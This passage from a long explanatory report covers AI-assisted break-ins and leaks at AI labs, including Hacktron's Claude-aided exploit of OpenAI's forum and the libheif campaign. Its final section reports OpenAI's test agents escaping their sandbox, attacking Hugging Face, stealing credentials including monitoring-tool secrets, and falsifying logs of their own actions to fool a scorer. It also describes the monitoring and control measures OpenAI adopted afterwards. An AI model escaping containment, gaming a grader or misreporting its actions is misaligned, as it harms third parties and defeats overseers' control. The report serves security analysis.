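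The summary on 凤凰网 includes responses from OpenAI and Discourse but none from Anthropic. Anthropic's statements about its models and its access programme are relevant, but they are not about the break-in. Hacktron's researchers decided to stop, but a verified user who kept going would get the same technical help, so a programme of this kind depends on choosing trustworthy people.

Attackers can avoid such programmes by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, but in the summer of 2026 these models were not yet good enough. Jaiswal found that two of them, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, completed most of the PostHog exploit but did not finish it. He put them roughly level with Opus 4.6, about four months behind the best models. In a later test listed in Hacktron's *Security research & insights*, two frontier models adapted a working exploit to a new target, while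 three open models failed. Epoch AI cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular that place GLM 5.2 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models would match Opus 5 at this work between late November 2026 and late February 2027.

### Claude or OpenAI's own design

Most headlines gave Claude a leading role. CBS News said "3 guys" hacked OpenAI with a rival's model, which gets the division of labour right. Trent responded with the title "Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did", where OpSec (operational security) mainly means the sign-in flaw. Bradbury, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, instead emphasized how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier.

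The rivalry in the headlines is incidental. Pedhapati got comparable work out of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 at about the same time.

Trent and Bradbury disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they are mostly explaining different things. OpenAI's design explains how far the intruders got. Trent is right that they needed the sign-in flaw but could have done without Claude. With that flaw in place, any other way of taking over the forum, such as using a stolen administrator's password, would have worked just as well.

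Claude's help explains how quickly the researchers worked. Trent accepts this too, and writes that work which used to take a specialist weeks is shrinking to hours. A few weeks might have mattered here, because Debian released its fix for libheif 15 days after Opus 5 came out. A team writing the exploit by hand might not have finished before the flaw was fixed, if the fix reached the forum's server. The researchers might also have succeeded with more days of Opus 4.8, as they had at PostHog. Still, organisations have long had time to install fixes because exploits were hard to write, and they now have less time.

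The security researcher Thomas Ptacek took a position close to Trent's on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that same month. He said that an open-weight model from 2025, with the right tools, could carry out such an attack on most networks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the episode surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI's defences were sounder. His argument applies to Hacktron's use of the sign-in flaw, which needed no advanced model, but not to the forum, where Opus 4.8, a much newer model than any from 2025, had failed for several sessions.

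Trent and Fredrikson disagree mainly about how bad OpenAI's mistake was. Trent considers it a failure that any competent security programme should have prevented. Fredrikson does not think OpenAI has been careless lately, and concludes that if this could happen to OpenAI, it could happen to anyone. Trent has the stronger argument on the sign-in flaw, because limiting what a forum's login can do is ordinary good practice and OpenAI managed it within a day. But most large companies have a similar mistake in their systems, and many of these mistakes remain because nobody skilled enough has had the time to look for a way to reach them. Fredrikson's warning applies to those companies even if OpenAI was careless.

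## The same image flaw at Slack, Meta, GitHub and other companies

Hacktron tested part of Fredrikson's warning. After getting into OpenAI's forum, its researchers asked how many other services depended on the same image decoder, and spent the following weeks attacking some of them. They published the results of this campaign, which they called HEIF Heist, on 17 September 2026, eight weeks after they first examined the forum's copy of libheif. Their targets included Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. None is known mainly for training AI models, though Meta does train them, so the campaign helps show whether the weakness was limited to AI labs.

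The name covers more than one flaw. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) described a single bug that developers had since patched. Hacktron uses the name for a class of attacks on two decoding libraries, libheif and libde265, and lists several generations of libheif as vulnerable. Hacktron's July attack on the forum worked because the server lacked an existing fix, so installing the latest libheif would have stopped it. The attack on Next.js used a flaw in the newest libheif of the time, which had no fixed version, so updating would not have protected a Next.js site in August.

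### Hacktron's claims and the companies' own records

| Target | Hacktron's claim | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | A logged-in user could run commands on the server | Discourse published an advisory confirming it |
| Next.js | Anyone could run commands, without logging in | Vercel, which makes Next.js, confirmed it for sites that had turned on AVIF conversion |
| GitHub Enterprise | A logged-in user could run commands | GitHub confirmed that commands could run, but described a timing flaw and no image library |
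| Slack | Running commands gave access to files | Hacktron links to a short video, not an advisory |
| Meta's "core product suite" | An image upload could run commands | Hacktron links to an advisory from libheif, not from Meta |
| An unnamed company | An attacker could steal users' tokens and keys to Amazon cloud accounts | Hacktron withheld the name |

The flaw is best documented in Next.js. Vercel released its patches on 25 August and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), only sites whose owners had explicitly enabled AVIF conversion were vulnerable, and Vercel had already protected the sites it hosts. Hacktron wrote in libheif's advisory that it had used the flaw to run commands on "multiple applications". The Hacker News noted that nobody had corroborated this, and that Hacktron's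 released demonstration proved only that an image could corrupt the program's memory. Vercel accepted that the flaw could lead to remote code execution, but this does not confirm that Hacktron broke into any particular application.

That demonstration was already public on 27 August, when libheif's developers still had not released the corrected version, 1.23.2. Vercel worked around this by turning off AVIF conversion, so Next.js passes AVIF images through unchanged. Other services could have done the same if they knew they were using libheif.

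GitHub Enterprise Server is the edition of GitHub that companies run on their own machines, so a flaw in it puts their source code at risk. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19118* (2026) carries GitHub's description of a race condition, in which an attacker exploits the gap between when a program checks something and when it uses it. The attacker needs an account that can already change a repository and must time several uploads precisely. GitHub rated the flaw 7.7 and credited a report through its bug bounty programme. Hacktron may have used the race to get a picture past a check and into the decoder, which would fit both descriptions, but this is a guess. GitHub's record is good evidence that an outsider could run commands on the server, but weak evidence that libheif was the reason.

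Hacktron is the only source for the claims about Slack and Meta. The lack of an advisory is weak evidence against them, because a company that runs its own service can fix it without asking customers to install anything. Hacktron would also risk its reputation by inventing a break-in at either company. Still, "core product suite" could mean a server with access to private messages or one that only shrinks profile pictures, and Hacktron has not said which. It probably did run commands at both companies, but how much it could have taken is unknown.

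Hacktron's list includes access tokens for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, found at a company it does not name. Such tokens may give access to whatever that company rents from Amazon, but they are not evidence of a flaw at Amazon. Johnson's summary could leave readers thinking that Amazon Web Services itself had leaked data.

### How one library reaches so many services

A service that accepts photographs from iPhones usually has to decode HEIC, and web developers like AVIF because it keeps image files small. Decoders for these formats are hard to write, so developers use an existing one, usually included with other software. Discourse got libheif, one such decoder, through ImageMagick and Debian, and Next.js gets it through sharp, a package that resizes and converts images.

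Sharp's maintainers note in an advisory, listed in Docker Scout's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c*, that most people use the ready-made files sharp provides. These files include their own copy of libheif, which updating the server's operating system does not update. On the Discourse forum, the operating system supplied the library instead, so updating Discourse alone could miss it. A company that runs both kinds of software may have two copies of libheif, each with its own flaws and its own source of updates.

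Even a single distributor's fixes can be hard to follow. Ubuntu's *USN-8683-1* (2026), a notice from 26 August, covers a libheif flaw that affected only three older Ubuntu releases and would probably only crash the program. It also covers one that affected only the 2024 release and might let an attacker run commands. The maintainers of packages for Julia, a programming language used mostly in science, distribute libheif separately and have to track its flaws too.

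Even an operator who knew about libheif could have followed official advice and still been open to attack in July. Months before the campaign, Snoke wrote for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle software flaws, urging vendors to move to version 1.21.0 or later because of an earlier bug. Versions up to 1.21.2 still contained the flaw that Hacktron's Claude session found on the forum.

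Some libheif flaws do damage without letting anyone run commands. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1096* describes one that can put pieces of a server's memory into the converted picture, which the attacker then downloads like any other image. Those pieces may include other users' data or the server's passwords and keys. A company could therefore have lost secrets even if it found no sign that anyone had run commands on its server.

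Security specialists have known about the general danger for years. *ImageMagick CVE-2016–3714*, a post on Discourse's own support forum, warned operators that a flaw in ImageMagick let attackers run commands, and told them to restrict what the program would accept. A decade later Discourse was still passing strangers' files to the same converter. Hacktron also mentions two image-handling flaws that spyware companies selling to governments used to break into iPhones. Those attacks were much harder than attacking an image converter on a server with no sandbox. A small team can now try this kind of attack on many services in a few weeks.

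Removing libheif would not solve the problem either. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reported flaws in Pillow, which many Python programs use to process images. These flaws involved other formats, including JPEG, so a service that had stopped accepting HEIC and AVIF after Hacktron's report would have needed to fix them separately if it used Pillow.

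### The cost of the campaign

Reports differ on whether Hacktron's figure of under $3,000 for AI tokens covers only the OpenAI break-in or the whole campaign. Trent applies it to the whole campaign and names Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Rails among the targets. Adding Discourse and Next.js makes six targets, at an average of under $500 each. That is much less than the $2,283 VPNCentral reported for Hacktron's Chrome exploit in April, but it is plausible because Chrome is a harder target and, after the forum, the researchers could adapt what they had instead of starting again.

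The $3,000 figure covers the tokens but not the researchers' time. Pedhapati's April estimate implies a rate of $200 an hour, so 15 hours of work would cost as much as all the tokens. Hacktron credits four researchers with the campaign, which lasted weeks, and an attacker without such people could not buy the same result for $3,000. But the AI bill is too small to limit how many companies a team that already has them attacks.

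Hacktron used Claude to get into the forum, but for HEIF Heist it credits Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, the software that gives the models tools and manages their work. Hacktron says developing an exploit with GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly one to three days, from the first probe to running commands on the remote server. Cornelißen says most targets took one to two days, and that the models started without knowing the target's exact version of libheif or its server setup.

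Hacktron has not explained how it divided the work between the two models, so the campaign doesn't show which is better at it. But if only Anthropic had blocked this kind of work, Hacktron could have continued with OpenAI's model, including against OpenAI itself.

One to three days is short compared with the 81 days Debian took to release its libheif fix after the public notice of the flaw used on the forum. An attacker who needed three days per target could have attacked 27 targets in that time, one after another. The real number would depend on how many attempts fail, and Hacktron has published only its successes. Without a count of the services it failed to enter, nobody can say what share of the web was vulnerable.

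### Thousands of uploads and one company that noticed

Some of these attacks succeeded only after thousands of uploads, and failed attempts repeatedly crashed the programs that process images. Yet as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify, which provides online shops for other businesses, noticed an attack. Shopify is not among the targets named on the campaign's website, but some entries there name no company, so it is unclear whether the attack on Shopify succeeded.

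The number of uploads alone would not reveal an attacker at a large company. Someone sending 5,000 pictures over two days would upload about one every 35 seconds, which Slack or Meta would hardly notice in its ordinary traffic. A single account whose pictures keep crashing the converter is much more unusual, and a company could block it automatically after a few crashes. Many companies probably don't look for this, because damaged photographs also cause crashes and the software restarts by itself. Trent thinks a company is relying on hope if its image converter can keep crashing without its security team hearing about it, and that is a fair view on this evidence.

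Hacktron can't rule out that a company spotted the uploads and said nothing, or fixed the problem without learning who had caused it. Its researchers also had no reason to copy out large amounts of data or do other things that set off many other alarms. Their experience suggests that companies are poor at noticing when someone gets in this way, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a lab would notice someone removing terabytes of model weights.

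Discourse ran the server for OpenAI's forum, so its staff were better placed than OpenAI's to see the crashes, but OpenAI had more to lose from a break-in. A company that connects its login to another firm's server needs a way to learn of problems there.

### The WordPress attack of October 2026

Hacktron kept the details of its forum exploit private, but other researchers soon worked out similar attacks. *WordPress libheif RCE* (Tiron, 2026) describes an attack, inspired by Hacktron's report, on the popular website software WordPress. The attack used a different libheif flaw and let someone who could upload pictures run commands on the server. Tiron works for Fortbridge, a security company that, like Hacktron, sells testing services.

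In the laboratory, the attack worked in 6 of 8 trials on Ubuntu and 22 of 24 on Debian, with a fresh set of server processes each time. These are high success rates for an attack on memory, though eight trials are too few to show that Ubuntu was harder to attack. The conditions were favourable, because Tiron had tailored the attack to two exact combinations of software and a fixed number of server processes. The attacker also needed at least an Author account, which lets a person publish posts, and most website owners give such accounts only to people they know.

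Most WordPress sites were therefore in less immediate danger than a Next.js site with AVIF conversion turned on. Tiron matters more as support for Hacktron's general claim, because a second team had gone from an uploaded picture to running commands in ordinary web software. Fortbridge had earlier done the same with another libheif flaw in a Next.js setup. The attacks on the forum, Next.js and WordPress involved at least three separate flaws in one library within a few months, so Hacktron is probably right to expect more.

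### The part that belonged to OpenAI

OpenAI was not unusually exposed to the image flaw, which also affected Slack, GitHub and makers of website software. The vulnerable server did not belong to OpenAI, and a retail chain with a Discourse forum would have been just as easy to break into.

What an intruder could do next depended on the company. At Slack, according to Hacktron, the compromised system gave access to files. At the unnamed company it exposed tokens and cloud keys, which suggests that OpenAI was not the only company where an image upload could lead to something far more valuable. But Hacktron describes a second flaw, in the company's own login system, only at OpenAI. To get from the forum to the code, rootxharsh and colleagues needed both that flaw and the access OpenAI had given its staff accounts.

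This mistake was more serious at OpenAI because its engineers use the company's own login, chatbot and coding agent, so an error in a customer product was also an error in its internal security. Slack and GitHub presumably face the same risk, since their employees also work with their own products. Other frontier labs may face it too, but HEIF Heist traced an image library, not login systems, so it offers no evidence on whether Anthropic or Google has a similar flaw.

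## Earlier exposures of internal material at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 Hacktron used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders had already reached internal material at OpenAI and Anthropic several times, and the published accounts of those cases don't mention attackers using AI. These earlier cases give some idea of how much internal material leaks without the use of AI.

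| Case | Route | What outsiders reached | Who noticed | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Intrusion by an undisclosed method | Discussions of AI designs | Not disclosed | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Codex flaw, December 2025 | Codex did not check some text properly | GitHub access tokens, in tests | The security company BeyondTrust | 104 days after BeyondTrust reported it |
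| Anthropic's website files, March 2026 | Storage that was public by default | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | Outside researchers and Fortune | The day Fortune told Anthropic |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Packaging mistake | About 500,000 lines of source code | A security researcher | The same day |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg reported it | About two weeks |
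| TanStack packages, May 2026 | Malware in borrowed software | Some OpenAI repositories and credentials | OpenAI | Two days |

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The forum was private and separate from the public help forum that Hacktron attacked. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, according to two anonymous sources cited in a New York Times article that The Star republished. According to FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, OpenAI told reporters that it had found and fixed the underlying flaw but did not say what the flaw was.

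It is hard to judge how much the hacker gained. Staff discussions can include the kind of know-how that RAND's specialists feared employees would give away in conversation, though they contain no working model.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not disclose it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

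The first reason is common, since companies announce intrusions mainly to warn people whose data may have been stolen. The second is weaker, because a private individual can sell stolen designs to a government, and the FBI was better equipped than OpenAI to identify the hacker. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from the press.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the firing politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed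 with many of his claims.

The intrusion supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If one person, apparently acting alone, could read the staff's technical discussions, a state service with a hundred specialists presumably could have too. The intrusion is not evidence that any state tried, or that one could have reached the models. Aschenbrenner also worried about foreign agents inside the company. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, accepted that hiring from around the world carried some risk, but said the company needed the best people.

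### Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026

In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Less than two years later, Anthropic publicly exposed a draft announcement for a model that it considered a serious hacking risk.

Anthropic kept its website's files in a store that anyone could query without logging in. Its content management system, the software it used to publish web pages, made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible this way. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted them at Fortune's request. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March, and the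 company closed off the files that day. It is unclear how long they had been accessible, so others may have found them earlier.

Most of the files seem to have been discarded images, banners and logos. A few were sensitive, including plans for a private retreat for chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

The most important exposed document was the draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that it expected similar models to find and use flaws faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same evening that Anthropic had confirmed the model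 existed.

Competitors learned about Anthropic's plans earlier than it wanted, but nobody got the model from these files. Anthropic described them as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture, which is consistent with Nolan's description. Anthropic blamed human error for the exposure and said its AI tools were not involved.

Nolan points out that AI coding tools make such files easier to find, because they can search public storage automatically and spot patterns in file names. AI might have saved some searching in this case, but the files were unprotected, and a person only had to know how to request them from the system.

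Five days later, on 31 March, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files, in a routine update. The update, released through the public software registry npm, included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X. Within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), developers had copied the code to GitHub and begun analysing it.

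InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that the software Anthropic used to build Claude Code produces source maps, a type of debugging file, unless a developer turns them off. Both March leaks therefore began with a default setting that an employee had to remember to change. Checking the finished package before release would have caught the second leak.

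Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak was "not a security breach". That is narrowly true, since nobody broke in, but keeping source code private is part of a company's security. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, that is arguably worse, because its normal safeguards failed to catch a mistake it had made before.

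The leaked code was for Claude Code's harness. Readers found about 40 tools in it, each with its own permission checks, and dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. One feature would let Claude Code keep working in the background while its user was away. Another would let it review its past sessions and learn from them.

They also found "Undercover Mode", which instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or the fact that it is an AI when it contributes to public software projects. The leaked code contained some codenames, but readers could not always tell what they meant. Paz thought Capybara was the upcoming model, while InfoQ listed it as a variant of Claude 4.6.

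Opinions differ on how much harm the leak did. One developer quoted by InfoQ said that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because every copy of Claude Code contained a compressed version of the program, and its instructions to the model were readable. Outside developers had reverse-engineered the tool before the leak. Another commenter called the leaked code a reference manual for designing an AI agent, and a third warned that attackers who know where the defences are can get around them more easily.

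The sceptics have the better case on the code itself. Original names and comments save a competitor time, but a determined one could have worked out much of this from the compressed version. OpenAI's main repository is different, because customers never receive a copy of it and it reportedly holds code related to the company's algorithms. Anthropic exposed far more code in March than Hacktron is known to have read in July, but that code was probably less sensitive. Nolan reported that the Claude Code leak exposed no model weights.

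### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

The group that reached Mythos Preview in April used access and information from two of Anthropic's suppliers and did not need a new software flaw. Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that one member had access through a job at a contractor. The group then guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

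Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes the group's members as users of a Discord channel who gathered information about unreleased models. They had used Mythos continuously since its release, but not for cyberattacks. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story, about two weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic said that none of its own systems were affected and that the access stayed within the supplier's environment, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos to keep people it had not chosen from using the model's abilities. Anthropic also said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists. Outsiders also noticed both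 March leaks first.

### The Codex flaw that BeyondTrust found

BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling access to accounts, found a flaw in Codex months before Hacktron used Codex to reach OpenAI's repository. Its researchers were studying how Codex connects to GitHub when they noticed an access token. Codex did not properly check some of the text that came with a task, so an attacker could use that text to run commands inside Codex's temporary environment and steal the token.

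The token soon expired, so the researchers automated stealing and using it. They also found a way to target several people using Codex on the same repository. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* says that the stolen tokens gave access to private code and might have let an attacker move from one company to another. It describes the research as long and complex. AI could help attackers most with this sort of work, judging by how quickly Hacktron developed its later exploits.

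BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix a week later. By 30 January 2026 OpenAI had added stronger protections and reduced what the tokens could access, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. OpenAI gave the flaw its highest priority rating on 5 February. BeyondTrust made the flaw public on 30 March, as SiliconANGLE reported that day. The delay was reasonable because it gave OpenAI time to finish the repair before anyone could copy the attack. BeyondTrust's findings showed a danger to Codex users but are not evidence that anyone stole their code.

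BeyondTrust warned that coding agents are "live execution environments with access to sensitive credentials and organizational resources". OpenAI fixed the particular flaw. But less than six months after OpenAI added those stronger protections, Hacktron reached OpenAI's code on GitHub through an employee's Codex account, without stealing a GitHub token.

### Malware in a borrowed package

The best-documented case of outsiders reaching a lab through a supplier or software package is OpenAI's in May 2026. A criminal group called TeamPCP put malware into npm packages from TanStack, a collection of free software for building web interfaces with more than 177 million downloads a week. The malware collected passwords and keys from developers' computers. The attack began on 11 May, according to Notebookcheck.

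OpenAI published its own account, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), two days later. The malware had reached two employees' devices. From there the attackers got into some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open, and took what OpenAI called limited credential material. OpenAI did not name the repositories, so it is unclear whether openai/openai was among them.

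The repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. Computers use these signatures to check that an app comes from the company named on it, so a thief with the certificates might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done this, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution. Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI apps.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised customer data, production systems or intellectual property. It had hired an outside forensics firm and disclosed the attack far sooner than it had the 2023 intrusion. But two days is early to be confident about what an intruder did, and the assurance comes from OpenAI, which has the most to lose from a serious breach.

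The same campaign hit other companies. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a system it used to manage code and had briefly contaminated some of its software packages, TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports. Mistral said its core repositories were untouched. GitHub traced the breach of about 3,800 of its internal repositories to a poisoned code editor extension, which had itself been compromised in the TanStack attack. TeamPCP reached several companies at once by poisoning software that many developers install, whereas Hacktron spent a day or more on each target even with AI.

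TeamPCP and Hacktron both reached OpenAI's internal code by taking over employees' access, 75 days apart. TeamPCP used infected devices, and Hacktron used ChatGPT accounts. Cleaning the two devices did not fix the weakness Hacktron later used, and fixing the forum and the sign-in system would not have stopped TeamPCP.

OpenAI already had a defence against poisoned packages but had not finished installing it. On 31 March, the day of the Claude Code leak, attackers published malicious versions of axios, another npm package. In response, OpenAI sped up the rollout of new controls on the packages its developers could install. The two infected devices still lacked these controls 41 days later, and OpenAI says the controls would have prevented the download.

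One of those controls makes a computer wait before it accepts a newly published package, so that others have time to find any malware in it. If the rule applied to every update, it would also delay security fixes, and Hacktron got into the forum because a fix for libheif was missing. A lab that uses the rule therefore needs a quick way to let urgent fixes through.

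## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, with no person directing each step. In the earlier cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, people broke in or found something that a lab had left open.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, two days before Hacktron began work on the help forum, OpenAI admitted that its models had done it during an internal test. Hugging Face traced the agents' actions back to 9 July, while OpenAI's August technical report shows them still preparing until 11 July, when they first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. The attack ended on 13 July.

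The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, and OpenAI's staff had given them only practice programs to attack. The agents got out of their closed test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software that supplied them with packages.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Researchers from Redwood Research and the testing organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

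Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' written reasoning and concluded that most were looking for information about the automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly to fool the scorer.

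### What the agents reached

Like Hacktron, the agents got in through an ordinary upload that a server processed automatically. They made and uploaded datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal credentials and later to run commands.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster (a group of servers managed together) and started a program with high privileges on another. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and workplace chat.

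The agents then copied four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed code in a private repository and opened a draft pull request. The change never became part of Hugging Face's main code, but the request started the company's automatic tests, which ran the agents' code. The case shows that an intruder can sometimes run code without a reviewer's approval. Whether a malicious pull request from Hacktron would have run code on OpenAI's machines depends on how OpenAI has set up its tests.

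The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem related to the test. Outside Hugging Face, they entered four accounts on four other services with credentials already exposed on the internet. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentioned access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and said the company was still assessing the damage. It did not mention the copied code, which later reports disclosed.

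SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not, and that once the agents could run commands, they relied mainly on exposed credentials. This fairly describes what happened inside Hugging Face, where shorter-lived credentials with fewer permissions would have limited the damage. But it understates the agents' success in discovering flaws themselves. Willison noted that the maker of the package software listed eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI.

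### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in. It cut the agents off about two and a half days after they first got data from its servers, and most of that time fell on a weekend. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its first response was slower than it wanted.

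The agents had taken over an outside server to use as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) uses these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). An attacker that can try thousands of approaches in a few days needs only a few to work, though it also leaves defenders far more evidence.

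Commercial frontier models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs, which were full of real attack commands, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Although Jaiswal had found GLM-5.2 unable to finish the PostHog exploit, it was good enough to analyse this attack after the fact.

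Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for approved security users. Such programmes can help defenders, but a company that applies during an attack may get approval too late.

### OpenAI's own research network

OpenAI had at least two chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test, and the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws they had found and let the security tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again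 shortly after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI took almost two weeks to connect any of this with Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's research network, separately from the Hugging Face attack. They gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that OpenAI used to detect intruders. The tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents stole the secrets at 14:43. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials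 among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its own systems.

The events of 19 July may matter more for the security of frontier labs than the attack on Hugging Face does. OpenAI uses this network to train and test models, so it is probably closer to the weights than a help forum is. OpenAI's report describes no theft of weights and says that customer data was unaffected. The agents were already running on the network, whereas an outside attacker would first have had to get onto it. But once the agents had broken out of their containers, little seems to have stopped them.

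Most of what is known about the research network comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour and excluded its safeguards, the extent of the compromise and its response. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be believable on the main points, but no independent check of the damage has been published.

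### What OpenAI promised in August

OpenAI's August plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. For containment, OpenAI is limiting its research systems to a short list of approved outside connections and running risky model code in virtual machines surrounded by two separate layers of network controls. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack the research network regularly, so that it finds weaknesses before others do.

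Other models monitor the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alignment work is meant to make models less inclined to cheat or to attack systems outside their task. The new incident procedures specify who can stop a test and when staff must involve other teams.

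The rule about pausing is probably the most useful of these changes. In June OpenAI got an alert and knew which test had caused it, but let the test continue, so better detection alone might have changed nothing. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate. Some of the tools, including one for halting tests across the company, were still in development in August.

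The plan covers OpenAI's research systems. Hacktron got in through the login system and staff accounts, so the plan would not have stopped it even if OpenAI had finished the work by July.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

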